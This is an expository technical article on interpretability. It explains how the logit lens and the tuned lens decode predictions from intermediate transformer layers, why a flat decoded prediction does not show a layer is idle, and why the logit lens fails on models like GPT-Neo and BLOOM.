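# What the logit lens and the tuned lens show about which transformer layers change a prediction

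## Background: reading a transformer's prediction before its last layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It processes the text in a series of layers. The largest GPT-2 model has 48 and GPT-3 has 96. Normally only the output of the last layer is turned into a prediction. The logit lens and the tuned lens decode the model's internal state after an earlier layer into a prediction of the same form, so researchers can see how the prediction changes from layer to layer. Often the decoded prediction is close to the final one well before the last layer, or hardly changes across several layers. Whether this means that the layers that barely change it do nothing depends on how a transformer stores information and passes it on.

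### From text to a prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. For example, one version of the Llama 3.1 model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token occupies one position in the text, and at each position the model keeps one vector, or list of numbers. In the GPT-2 model that nostalgebraist examined in *interpreting GPT* (2020), the post that introduced the logit lens, the vector has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

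At the outset the vector represents little more than the token itself. Every layer then changes it by addition:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector entering layer l, and F is the function that layer computes. Each layer has its own F, which also uses the vectors at earlier positions. Because layers only add to the vector, its value at any depth is the starting vector plus all the additions so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing itself. What one layer adds remains available to every later layer until one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

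F has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head takes a weighted average of what it reads at the current position and at earlier ones, then adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. It cannot draw on later positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network in its own right) works within one position: its input is that position's vector and nothing else. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the sequence for the usual design:

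a = Attention(Norm(h(l)))
m = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a))
h(l+1) = h(l) + a + m

Norm brings the copy of the vector that enters each part to a standard size and leaves the residual stream itself alone.

The model normalises the vector once more after the last layer. Many recent models do this by dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. The unembedding, a fixed matrix, then converts the result into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

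The model does all this at every position, so a text of a hundred tokens yields a hundred predictions, each for the token that follows. The model uses the vector at each position to predict the next token and, through attention, to inform its predictions at later positions. Decoding the vector gives only a prediction of the next token.

### Measures of change

A lens converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into a probability distribution over the next token, called the decoded prediction. The logit lens does this by applying the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. The tuned lens applies a learned map before those two steps, fitted separately for each layer to match the model's final output.

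How close a decoded prediction is to the final one depends on what one counts. Top-token agreement is the coarsest measure: the share of positions at which the most probable decoded token is also the most probable token in the final output. For the rank of the final token, one takes the model's eventual top token and finds its place in the decoded ordering, anywhere from 1 to 50,257 in GPT-2. nostalgebraist looked at both, and also at the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which takes in the whole distribution. With p for the final distribution and q for the decoded one, it is

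D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Otherwise it is the average number of extra bits per token that it costs to encode tokens drawn from p with a code designed for q. It is not a distance. Swapping p and q changes the value, and the divergences of successive steps do not add up along a path, a caution that nostalgebraist added to the post after a reader's comment.

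The settling layer is the layer after which the top decoded token no longer changes. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call this quantity prediction depth in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

A layer can change the prediction by one of these measures but not by another. The top token can stay the same while its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.95, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a change of a hundredth of a bit can switch which one is on top. A flat curve of KL divergence from the final output also does not prove that the prediction stayed the same, since two quite different distributions can be equally far from the final one.

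### A layer that looks idle and is not

A simple example is a model with a two-token vocabulary (A and B), two layers, and a residual stream with two coordinates. The model has no final normalisation, and its unembedding uses only the first coordinate, d, as the logit of A minus the logit of B. The softmax then gives A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The state starts at (0.5, 0). Layer 1 adds (0, 3). Layer 2 subtracts the second coordinate from the first.

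| | Residual stream | Probability of A | Top token | Rank of B | KL divergence from the final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.62 | A | 2 | 0.96 bits |
| After layer 1 | (0.5, 3) | 0.62 | A | 2 | 0.96 bits |
| After layer 2 | (−2.5, 3) | 0.08 | B | 1 | 0 |

The divergence after layer 1 comes from the two tokens' terms: 0.076 × log₂(0.076/0.622) is −0.23, and 0.924 × log₂(0.924/0.378) is 1.19, which together make 0.96 bits. (With the two distributions swapped it would be 1.40.)

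The model needs both layers to predict B, even though the decoded prediction changes only at layer 2 and layer 1 appears to do nothing by every measure in the table. Without layer 1, layer 2 receives (0.5, 0) and subtracts zero, so the model predicts A with probability 0.62 instead of B with probability 0.92. Skipping layer 2 instead gives the same result.

In real transformers, Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings and the unembedding mostly interact with a relatively small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of them free for layers to store information. The second coordinate of the example represents that storage. The example leaves out the final normalisation. If it were included, layer 1's addition would lengthen the vector, and normalising would then shrink the first coordinate in proportion, pulling the decoded probability of A towards a half.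 In a state with thousands of coordinates, one addition of ordinary size has a much milder effect.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how far trained models depend on such combinations. For two layers i and j, with j the later one, they compute

δ(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

where g is a layer's addition. This is the part of layer j's addition that exists only because layer i acted before it. In the example it is (−3, 0), which is the whole of what layer 2 adds, so the ratio of its length to the length of layer 2's addition is 1. For neighbouring layers in seven open models the ratio averaged between 0.52 and 0.80 at the end of training, up from 0.30 to 0.43 at the earliest available checkpoint. The example is thus an extreme case of something ordinary. A large δ need not mean a large change in the prediction, but Kim and Lim also tested the consequences, for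 groups of two to six neighbouring layers. They deleted the part of the computation that needed the whole group and compared the damage with that from deleting a random vector of equal length. Deleting the joint part harmed the model's predictions of text more in all 35 combinations of model and group size.

### Direct and total effect

Causal analysis distinguishes a layer's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is how the layer's own addition to the residual stream changes the output scores, with later layers held fixed. The total effect is how much the output changes when the layer is removed and all later layers run on the altered state. In the example, layer 1 has a direct effect of zero on the logit difference, but removing it raises that difference by 3. Layer 2 is the last layer, so its total effect comes entirely from its direct effect.

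*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) connects the direct effect to the unembedding. The final state is a sum of additions. If the scale factor of the final normalisation is fixed at its value in the actual run, the logits are also a sum, with one term per layer. Each term is that layer's addition passed through the unembedding, and this is the layer's direct effect. The change in logit-lens scores across a layer is therefore the layer's direct effect, up to a shift in the scale factor. (The correspondence is looser for the tuned lens, whose learned map differs from layer to layer.) If the logit-lens prediction stays flat across a layer, that layer's direct effect is close to zero or close to equal for all tokens, but its total effect remains unknown.

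McGrath and colleagues measured the total and direct effects of every attention and MLP layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". To remove a layer's contribution, they replaced its output with the same layer's output on other prompts. Csordás and colleagues instead skip the layer and pass the incoming state on unchanged. The choice can affect the result, since either method may put later layers in a state that would never occur in normal use. McGrath and colleagues found that the two measures disagreed in most layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, like layer 1 of the example. The test covers only factual recall, and only the score of the top token at the last position of the prompt, so it doesn't show how often the measures would disagree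 on ordinary text.

A layer can matter a great deal even when it barely changes the state. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) compared the angle between the vectors entering and leaving a layer with the accuracy lost when they removed that layer. Layer 16 of the open model OLMo turns its input very little, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets and reduced the model to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They explain this as a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a subtle change. They also prove that for any angle, however small, someone could build a transformer in which removing the layer with the smallest angle takes accuracy from perfect to zero. That proof concerns a purpose-built network, so the OLMo measurement is stronger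 evidence. Across OLMo's layers and tasks, the angle was nearly useless as a guide to the damage (a correlation of −0.15), though it was a better guide in another open model, Pythia (−0.46). The researchers did not decode any predictions here, so layer 16 resembles the example's layer 1 but may not be an instance of the same effect.

### What a flat decoded prediction leaves open

What follows about a layer, then, when the decoded prediction barely changes across it? It is easy to slide between three claims:

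1. The layer does not change the decoded prediction.
2. Removing the layer does not change the model's output at that position.
3. The layer affects nothing at later positions.

A lens can establish only claims about the decoded prediction. It is what Lincroft and colleagues call an observational technique, one that reads the internal state without altering it. Later layers may rely on information that does not appear as a top-ranked token, so finding out what the model's output depends on requires intervening on the state. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the logit lens to transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, therefore pairs its lens readings with interventions.

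In the example, the decoded prediction stays flat at a layer whose removal changes the output. McGrath and colleagues describe the reverse in a toy erasure circuit, where a later component subtracts whatever an earlier one added. The decoded prediction jumps at the earlier component and jumps back at the later one, but removing the earlier component does not change the output. So a layer's effect on the decoded prediction does not prove whether the layer is needed.

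A layer can affect later positions without changing the prediction at its own. In a modified version of the example, layer 2 is an attention layer with a single head, which always reads the second coordinate at the previous position and subtracts it from the first coordinate at the current position. If the previous position holds a zero in that coordinate, the decoded probability of A at the current position stays at 0.62 throughout, and skipping layer 1 at that position leaves the output at 0.62. At the next position, however, layer 2 now reads a 0 instead of a 3, so the logit difference is 3 higher than it would be with layer 1 in place. Layer 1 is therefore not idle, if "idle" means that removing the layer changes neither the current prediction nor anything at later positions. A researcher can detect this effect only by removing the layer at one position and measuring what changes at the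 positions after it.

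## GPT-2 decoded layer by layer with the logit lens

In the blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens by applying the step that normally follows GPT-2's last layer to the output of earlier layers as well. The post used the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and 1.558 billion parameters. GPT-2 suits this experiment because it uses a matrix, W, to turn each token into its starting vector and the transpose of W to turn the last vector into logits. The first and last vectors can therefore both be translated into tokens, and nostalgebraist wanted to know whether the vectors in between can be too.

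### The formula

Let h(l) be the vector entering layer l, and let F_l, F_(l+1) and so on up to F_L be what the remaining layers add to it. The model's final logits are

logits = W_U Norm( h(l) + F_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_L )

where W_U is the unembedding (in GPT-2, the transpose of W). The logit lens leaves out everything still to come:

lens logits = W_U Norm( h(l) )

The softmax of the logits is the decoded prediction. Belrose and colleagues derive the lens by setting the later layers' additions to zero. In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a special case of a more general expansion, similar to a Taylor series, which splits a model's computation into a remainder and explicit paths from input to output.

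Some accounts, such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), write the formula without the normalisation. Leaving it out can change the order of the tokens as well as make the distribution sharper or flatter. The order can change because GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries and applies learned constants, in addition to dividing the vector by a positive number. Division alone would affect only how sharp the distribution is. The plots in the 2020 post include the normalisation but leave out its learned constants.

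The logit lens measures how close a layer's state is to one that the output step can decode directly into the answer. It does not estimate what later layers will do to that state. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers it to the tuned lens because the study is about that closeness.

### One passage, three measures

The post's main example is twenty tokens from the middle of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The model had all the preceding text as context. For every second layer, nostalgebraist plotted the top decoded token at each position.

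In the earliest layers the top token is sometimes nonsense. The guesses in the layers after that are usually wrong but make some sense. After "We train GPT-3", one intermediate guess is "000", as if the text were about to mention GPT-3000. After "GPT-3, an", the guesses include "enormous" and "massive", although "massive" doesn't fit after "an". After the fragment "aut", the lens first shows "oreceptor", which would make the biology term "autoreceptor", and later the correct "oregressive". Refinement doesn't always lead to the right answer. After "model with 175", the lens shows "million" and finally a comma, but the text has "billion".

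By the middle layers, the model's eventual top token usually ranked near the top of the decoded tokens, even where the leading candidates were still in the wrong order. The KL divergence from the final distribution also fell fairly smoothly with depth, often reaching a low value long before layer 48. These results come from a few short texts in one model, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

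The first layer changed the prediction most. Before any layer acted, the token's starting vector decoded to a distribution with nearly all its probability on the input token. After one layer, the decoded prediction already resembled the final output more than it resembled the input. The input seemed to disappear at once, whereas nostalgebraist had expected a gradual turnover from early layers that looked like the input to late layers that looked like the output.

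A reader's comment weakened this conclusion. The KL plots all measured divergence from the final output, D(final‖layer), and the picture of one jump followed by a smooth approach treats those values as distances along a path. KL divergence is asymmetric, so it is not a distance. Suppose the decoded starting vector gives every token other than the input a probability of one in a trillion. If the final prediction is certain of some other token, the divergence is log₂(10¹²), or about 40 bits. Much of the apparent jump therefore reflects how sharply peaked the decoded starting vector is. In the other direction, D(input‖layer) depends mainly on how much probability the layer gives the input token. A layer that still gives it one chance in a thousand scores only about 10 bits.

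nostalgebraist added plots of this second kind. The fast jump after the first layer was still there, but it was far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. How well it survived depended on context as well as on the token: three commas in the same passage followed quite different courses. So the first layer pushes the input token down the list without erasing it.

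GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is one possible reason for such an early change. Every transformer has a direct path from the starting vector to the unembedding that passes through no layer. Elhage and colleagues show that, on its own, this path is best used to predict the next token from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". Sharing the matrix interferes with this because, apart from normalisation, the path's score for one token following another is the dot product of their vectors, so "Obama" after "Barack" scores the same as "Barack" after "Obama". A token's score for following itself is the squared length of its own vector, so the starting vector, if no layer changes it, amounts to a prediction that the token will repeat. Some layer has to correct that, but this argument doesn't explain why the first layer should do so much of it.

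nostalgebraist also considered whether the model stores an input token such as "plasma" as "the kind of word that comes after plasma", but doubted it. The earliest decoded tokens would then look like guesses made without context, and as often as not they are oddities such as "Garland". Later work gives the idea some support. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) found parts of trained models of up to a billion parameters that predict the next token from the current token alone, and found that these parts are critical to the models' performance. This does not show, however, that the models store their input this way.

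### Why a middle layer can be decoded, and why it need not be

Training a model to predict text does not guarantee that the unembedding will produce sensible predictions from its intermediate states. nostalgebraist imagines a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily. Later layers can account for the rotation because it loses no information, but the lens cannot, because it multiplies the rotated vector by a matrix made for the unrotated one.

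The two-coordinate model from the previous section shows the effect. After layer 1, its state is (0.5, 3), and the lens gives token A a probability of 0.62. Suppose layer 1 also turned the state by 90 degrees, to (−3, 0.5). The lens would then use −3 as the logit difference and give A a probability of 0.05. If layer 2 began by turning the state back, the model's final probability for A would still be 0.08.

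This can happen only if the rotation differs between the intermediate layer and the output. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The unembedding is one of those matrices, so the lens readings do not change either. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for making models smaller, works out both cases for transformers whose normalisation only rescales the vector, and shows how to convert models like GPT-2 to that form. With a single rotation Q throughout, the factor Q on the state cancels with its inverse in the unembedding. With a separate rotation Q_l for each block, the model computes the same function only if its residual connections multiply the passing vector by an extra matrix, Q_(l−1)ᵀQ_l.

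An ordinary transformer has no such matrix. Its residual connection passes the vector on unchanged, which is the first reason nostalgebraist gives for why the lens works. A layer that adds nothing does not change the basis, the set of directions in which the vector stores its information. To rotate the vector, a layer would have to compute the difference between the old vector and the rotated one and add it, which would use some of the layer's capacity for no obvious benefit.

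The second reason to expect decoded predictions to change gradually is weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises the sum of the squared weights. A total change of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1² = 1 if one layer makes all of it, but only 48 × (1/48)² = 1/48 if 48 layers share it equally. By this reasoning, training favours many small steps over one large one. But the calculation only holds for layers whose effect is proportional to a single set of weights. An MLP multiplies by two matrices in sequence. If their sizes are a and b and the layer's effect is a × b, the smallest penalty for an effect of size c is 2c, so 48 small steps incur the same total penalty as one large step. The residual connection seems the better explanation.

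*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run a language model on someone else's server without revealing the text. The user's computer multiplies the token vectors by a secret rotation, and the server runs a version of the model with its weights rotated to match. An attacker tries to recover the tokens by comparing what the server receives with the public table of token vectors, which in GPT-2 is also the unembedding. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the rotation cut token recovery from over 35%, counting the ten best candidates, to at most 1.3%. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts) rose by only 0.4%, because the method needs a simpler normalisation. The rotation itself doesn't change the output.

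Ordinary training produces nothing so extreme, but it doesn't keep the states perfectly aligned. Ashkboos and colleagues first planned to use one rotation for a whole model, but found that the states' main directions of variation differed from block to block. The lens can therefore work well on one model and badly on another, and it often fails on GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

### The iterative-guess view

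nostalgebraist's interpretation of the plots is that GPT "mostly 'thinks in predictive space'". It turns its input into a guess about the next token almost immediately, and then refines that guess in light of the guesses at other positions, which it is refining too. The post also gives a reason why a model might work like this. The vector at each position starts out representing one token and must end up representing the next, so the more layers it spends looking like the first, the fewer remain for producing the second. Belrose and colleagues take up the same idea as iterative inference, in which each layer makes an incremental update to a latent prediction. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, defend a version that they call "Guess-then-Refine".

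The mathematical argument for the view is older than the logit lens, and comes from image recognition. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, studied image classifiers that also work by adding to a running state. Let loss(h) be the error that results from applying the final classifier directly to state h. If each layer's addition is small, then

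loss(final state) ≈ loss(h(l)) + Σ F_j · ∇loss(h(j))

where the sum runs over the layers from l onwards and ∇loss is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. Training reduces the left-hand side, so it pushes the sum on the right to be negative. Layers can achieve this by adding vectors that point against the gradient, each of which improves the prediction a little.

In the classifiers that Jastrzębski and colleagues tested, the additions did point that way, most clearly in the higher layers. Accuracy rose gradually when they attached the classifier after successive layers in the last part of the network. Many of the images that a late layer newly classified correctly were borderline cases, where a probability shift of less than ten percentage points changed the answer. In two of the four network designs, however, the first few layers changed the state drastically, and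 removing the first layer ruined the model's accuracy. The researchers conclude that such layers build new representations and the higher layers refine them.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the addition pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The alignment was far stronger than chance would produce, but still weak. The cosine of the angle never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, so at most 0.25% of an addition's squared length lay along the gradient. When they deleted layers one at a time, only deleting the first noticeably harmed the model's average performance.

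This is good evidence for a tendency, but much weaker evidence that every layer serves to improve the current guess, because the argument constrains only the sum of the layers' terms. In the two-coordinate model, layer 1 adds (0, 3), while the loss at that point depends only on the first coordinate. The layer's term in the sum is therefore zero, yet the layer is still necessary. The main rival account, the circuit hypothesis, accommodates such layers more easily. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, describes it as the view that individual components play specialised roles along distinct pathways. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a specialised component may write something that no one can decode as a token, and a later component may use it to refine the guess.

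nostalgebraist was careful about the limits of the method, and called it a lens because it is one way of extracting information from the model's states. The post expects those states to contain other information that logits over tokens do not reveal.

### The copied word "plasma"

One of the post's examples shows how much the lens can miss. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a short text about the meanings of the word "plasma". The first sentence contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and gives one meaning, a state of matter. The second begins "Other times, when people say plasma" and breaks off there. At the second "say", the model correctly predicts "plasma". The word ranks poorly until the very last layers, where it rises to the top, even though the phrase "when people say" has already occurred word for word. In another example, a text repeats itself, and even after several rounds the repetition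 shows up only in the upper half of the network. Copying can appear earlier in other cases, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one in a twelve-layer model where the copied token could enter the top twenty at layer 6.

The model can't have predicted "plasma" from general knowledge alone, since many other words could follow "when people say". It must have used attention to copy the word from earlier in the text. An attention head reads the vectors at earlier positions as they enter its own layer. If a head in layer 45 did the copying, the vector at the first "plasma" still identified the word after 44 layers, although by then it was being used to predict what follows "plasma". Otherwise, an earlier layer had already moved the information to the second "say", in a form that the lens does not decode as "plasma". In both cases, the model held the information before the lens showed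 it at the second "say".

The plots against the input support the first possibility. At the first "plasma", the input token still ranked unusually high through the later layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later layers can copy them, but noted that the tokens "G" and "PT" in the passage about GPT-3 were not well preserved, even at their first appearance.

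Copying also requires the model to find the right word to copy. Elhage and colleagues describe a mechanism for this in small transformers, called an induction head, which needs at least two attention layers. At each position, a head in an earlier layer records which token came just before. A head in a later layer then looks for a position whose recorded token matches the current one, and copies the word at that position. In the plasma text, the earlier head would write "preceded by *say*" into the vector at the first "plasma". That record need not affect the prediction made there, so the lens could show no change at the layer that writes it, even though the copy a dozen tokens later would depend on it.

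The decoded predictions can't show whether GPT-2 handles this text in the same way. One could test this by replacing the vector at the first "plasma", one layer at a time, with the vector from a text that has a different word there. If the replacement no longer changed the prediction at the second "say" from some layer onward, the model would already have copied what it needed by that layer. The 2020 post reports no such interventions.

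## GPT-Neo and BLOOM: why the logit lens fails and how the tuned lens corrects it

In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT* about trying the logit lens on other models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, among them GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. On GPT-Neo the lens produced almost nothing useful. nostalgebraist then kept the model's last layer as part of the lens, so that an intermediate state skips every later layer except that one:

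extended lens logits = W_U Norm( h(l) + F_L(h(l)) )

Keeping GPT-Neo's last layer when applying the logit lens helped only in part, so that layer is not the only one that converts the state into a form the unembedding can use. Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 2.7B an excerpt from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Even with the last layer kept, the logit lens yielded no sensible predictions before layer 21. Their method, the tuned lens, yielded sensible predictions from earlier layers, so those layers already contained the information that the logit lens failed to decode.

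The logit lens fails in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual model with a vocabulary of over 250,000 tokens, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half their layers, the top decoded token is often the input token itself. This is probably because the vector still contains much of the input token's embedding, which the unembedding scores like any other part of the vector, and not because the models expect every word to repeat.

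### The bias of the logit lens

Even where the logit lens gives plausible tokens, it can favour some of them regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measure this with averages. Let p̄(v) be the probability that the final output gives to token v, averaged over all positions in a large body of text, and let q̄(v) be the same average for the decoded prediction at one layer. The bias at that layer is

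bias = D(p̄‖q̄)

The bias is zero if the lens gives every token the same average probability as the final output does, even if it distributes that probability badly among positions. Suppose the final output gives token A a probability of 0.9 at half the positions and 0.1 at the other half, while a lens gives it 0.5 everywhere. The bias is zero, even though the lens doesn't distinguish the two halves and its average divergence from the final output is 0.53 bits. A large bias, however, always means a large average divergence, because the divergence between two averages can never exceed the average of the divergences. A lens with a bias of 4 bits is therefore at least 4 bits from the final output, averaged over positions.

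For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, again with the last layer kept. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens that the model favours overall about a sixteenth of the probability they should get, on a logarithmic average. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues computed the same measure between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger, and got 0.0068 bits. The lens's output at a middle layer of GPT-Neo differs from the model's final output by about 600 times that amount.

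This kind of bias can mislead someone who follows a single word through the layers. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applies lenses to language models that take in images, and checks whether "dog" or "cat" scores higher at each patch of an image. Under the logit lens, on pictures with a cat and no dog, "dog" beat "cat" on the cat's own patches until about layer 45. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the rate of these false wins from the rate at which "dog" won on real dogs. With six pictures of each animal, the test illustrates the problem more than it measures it, but it shows why a word's high rank means little without a comparison case.

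Belrose and colleagues also object to bias because of how people read the decoded predictions, namely as a belief that the model revises as each layer brings in new evidence. Probability theory limits how a rational belief can move. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(H|E) P(E) + P(H|not E) P(not E)

The present belief therefore equals the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. If someone's belief in H is now 0.2, and they have a one in ten chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.65, then not seeing that evidence must lower it to 0.15. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a short account of this principle, identifies it with the law of total expectation.

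Anyone who breaks this rule can be made to lose money. For example, suppose the logit lens at some layer gives "the" an average probability of 0.01, while the final output gives it 0.04, and "the" really does come next at 4% of positions. A gambler who buys a ticket for 0.01 at every position, with each ticket paying 1 if the next token is "the", gains 0.03 per position on average without reading the text. This rules out treating the logit lens's probabilities in GPT-Neo as the model's beliefs so far. It doesn't show that the network is flawed, because a network's layers need not behave like a rational agent, and a model could pass through states that decode to biased predictions and still end with a good one.

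### Why earlier states do not fit the unembedding

The logit lens leaves out what the later layers add, and these additions need not average to zero. Suppose the last ten layers together add roughly the same vector c whatever the text. The model's output step is then adapted to states that contain c, but the lens gives it states without c. This biases the lens, which scores the tokens that c promotes too low at every position.

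A few coordinates of the state can distort the reading because they vary far more than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel called them rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) and found that they dominate the usual measures of similarity between states. They respond strongly to full stops and to the first position of a text. From layer 2 to layer 11 of GPT-2, tokens in the first position have an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Belrose and colleagues found two such dimensions in Pythia 12B, both appearing at layer 4.

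A rogue dimension affects all the other coordinates through the final normalisation. Suppose a state has 1,000 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100. Its root mean square is about 3.3, compared with 1 without the large coordinate, so normalising shrinks the ordinary coordinates to less than a third of their size. A logit difference of 5 that depends on them falls to 1.5. If only two tokens have a meaningful chance, the probability of the more likely one drops from 0.99 to 0.82. When later layers cancel the large coordinate before the output, this drop appears in the lens's prediction but not in the model's output.

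The remaining cause is a more gradual change that Belrose and colleagues call representational drift, in which the same feature may have a different direction in the residual stream at different depths. They measured the cosine similarity between the covariance matrices of different layers in Pythia 12B. These matrices record how much each coordinate varies and how far each pair of coordinates varies together. The two rogue dimensions dominated the results at first, but with those removed, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. The matrix at the last layer often differs sharply from the ones just before it. FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of the accompanying software, explains that states may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer.

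### Building the translator

The cure for a missing average is to put one back. Belrose and colleagues first replace the zero with a learned vector b_l, one for each layer:

debiased lens(h(l)) = LogitLens( h(l) + b_l )

A constant vector cannot turn a direction back or shrink a rogue dimension, so they also let the lens multiply the state by a learned matrix A_l:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens( A_l h(l) + b_l )

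The matrix and the vector together are the translator for layer l. The model's final normalisation and unembedding stay unchanged. For a state of 1,600 numbers, as in the largest GPT-2, a translator has about 2.6 million learned parameters. A new unembedding for each layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues also tried training these unembeddings, and found that they needed more training steps and larger batches and often ended with worse predictions.

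Training adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the average of

D( final output ‖ TunedLens(h(l)) )

over many positions. The target is the model's own final distribution, and the word that really comes next plays no part. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation. If the target were the real next word, the translator might learn to use clues in the state that the model itself ignores. The loss removes that incentive, but does nothing to confine the translator to what the model has worked out by layer l.

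If the translator could be any function, the decoded prediction that minimizes the loss for a state h would be the average of the model's final predictions over all the texts that lead to h at that layer. Suppose two equally common kinds of text lead to the same state, but the later layers, drawing on other positions, end up giving some token a probability of 0.9 for one kind and 0.1 for the other. The best prediction at layer l is then 0.5, which the model outputs for neither kind. A real translator only approximates this average, since it is an affine map and works on one position at a time. The tuned lens still has much less bias than the logit lens because such averages obey the law of total expectation. Its low bias is therefore evidence that the training worked, but doesn't show that the model revises its predictions rationally.

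Every translator starts as the identity map (A_l leaves the state unchanged and b_l is zero), so before training the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with momentum, with 262,144 tokens per step, or about 65 million in total. The learning rate starts at 1.0, or 0.25 if the lens keeps the model's last layer, and falls linearly. Where possible, Belrose and colleagues trained on part of the validation text from the model's own pretraining, and evaluated on 16.4 million tokens from a separate part. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses nearly the same procedure for newer models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B.

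Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, reached a similar method independently. They fit a matrix A by ordinary linear regression, so that A h(l) comes as close as possible to the state at a later layer:

minimise Σ ‖ A h(l) − h(m) ‖², with m later than l

This needs far less computation than training with the KL divergence, and 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia were enough. Squared error penalises errors in every coordinate, even those the unembedding hardly uses, while the KL divergence penalises only errors that change the decoded prediction. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the regression raised agreement with the final top token by more than 20 percentage points at layers up to 44. In the first ten layers of BERT, a model that fills in blanks in a text, reading the states directly gave almost no agreement with the final output, while the regression gave between 8% and 52%,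 depending on the layer and on how many top candidates count as a match. Neither team compared the two methods.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a reason not to treat a trained translator as a measurement of how the model's coordinates have changed, because equally good translators can decode different top tokens. To fit lenses to models as large as Llama 3.3 70B, they restrict the matrix to the identity plus a low-rank correction, which acts on only a few directions. They compared these translators with unrestricted ones on GPT-2 Small. When the correction had as many learned numbers as the unrestricted matrix, it matched the final output equally well (a divergence of 0.539 against 0.543, in nats or bits depending on the logarithm), but the two lenses agreed on the top token at only 79% of positions, averaged over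 layers.

### Better predictions, and what they leave open

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise, in bits, at the actual next token. A perplexity of 16 is equivalent to guessing among 16 equally likely tokens. Belrose and colleagues report lower perplexity for the tuned lens than for the logit lens across the Pythia models, GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens helped whether or not they kept the model's last layer in the lens, so its translators provide a benefit that nostalgebraist's extension, which only keeps that layer, does not.

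*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives figures for a twelve-layer model, measured on 204,800 tokens. They show how often the top decoded token was the actual next token:

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

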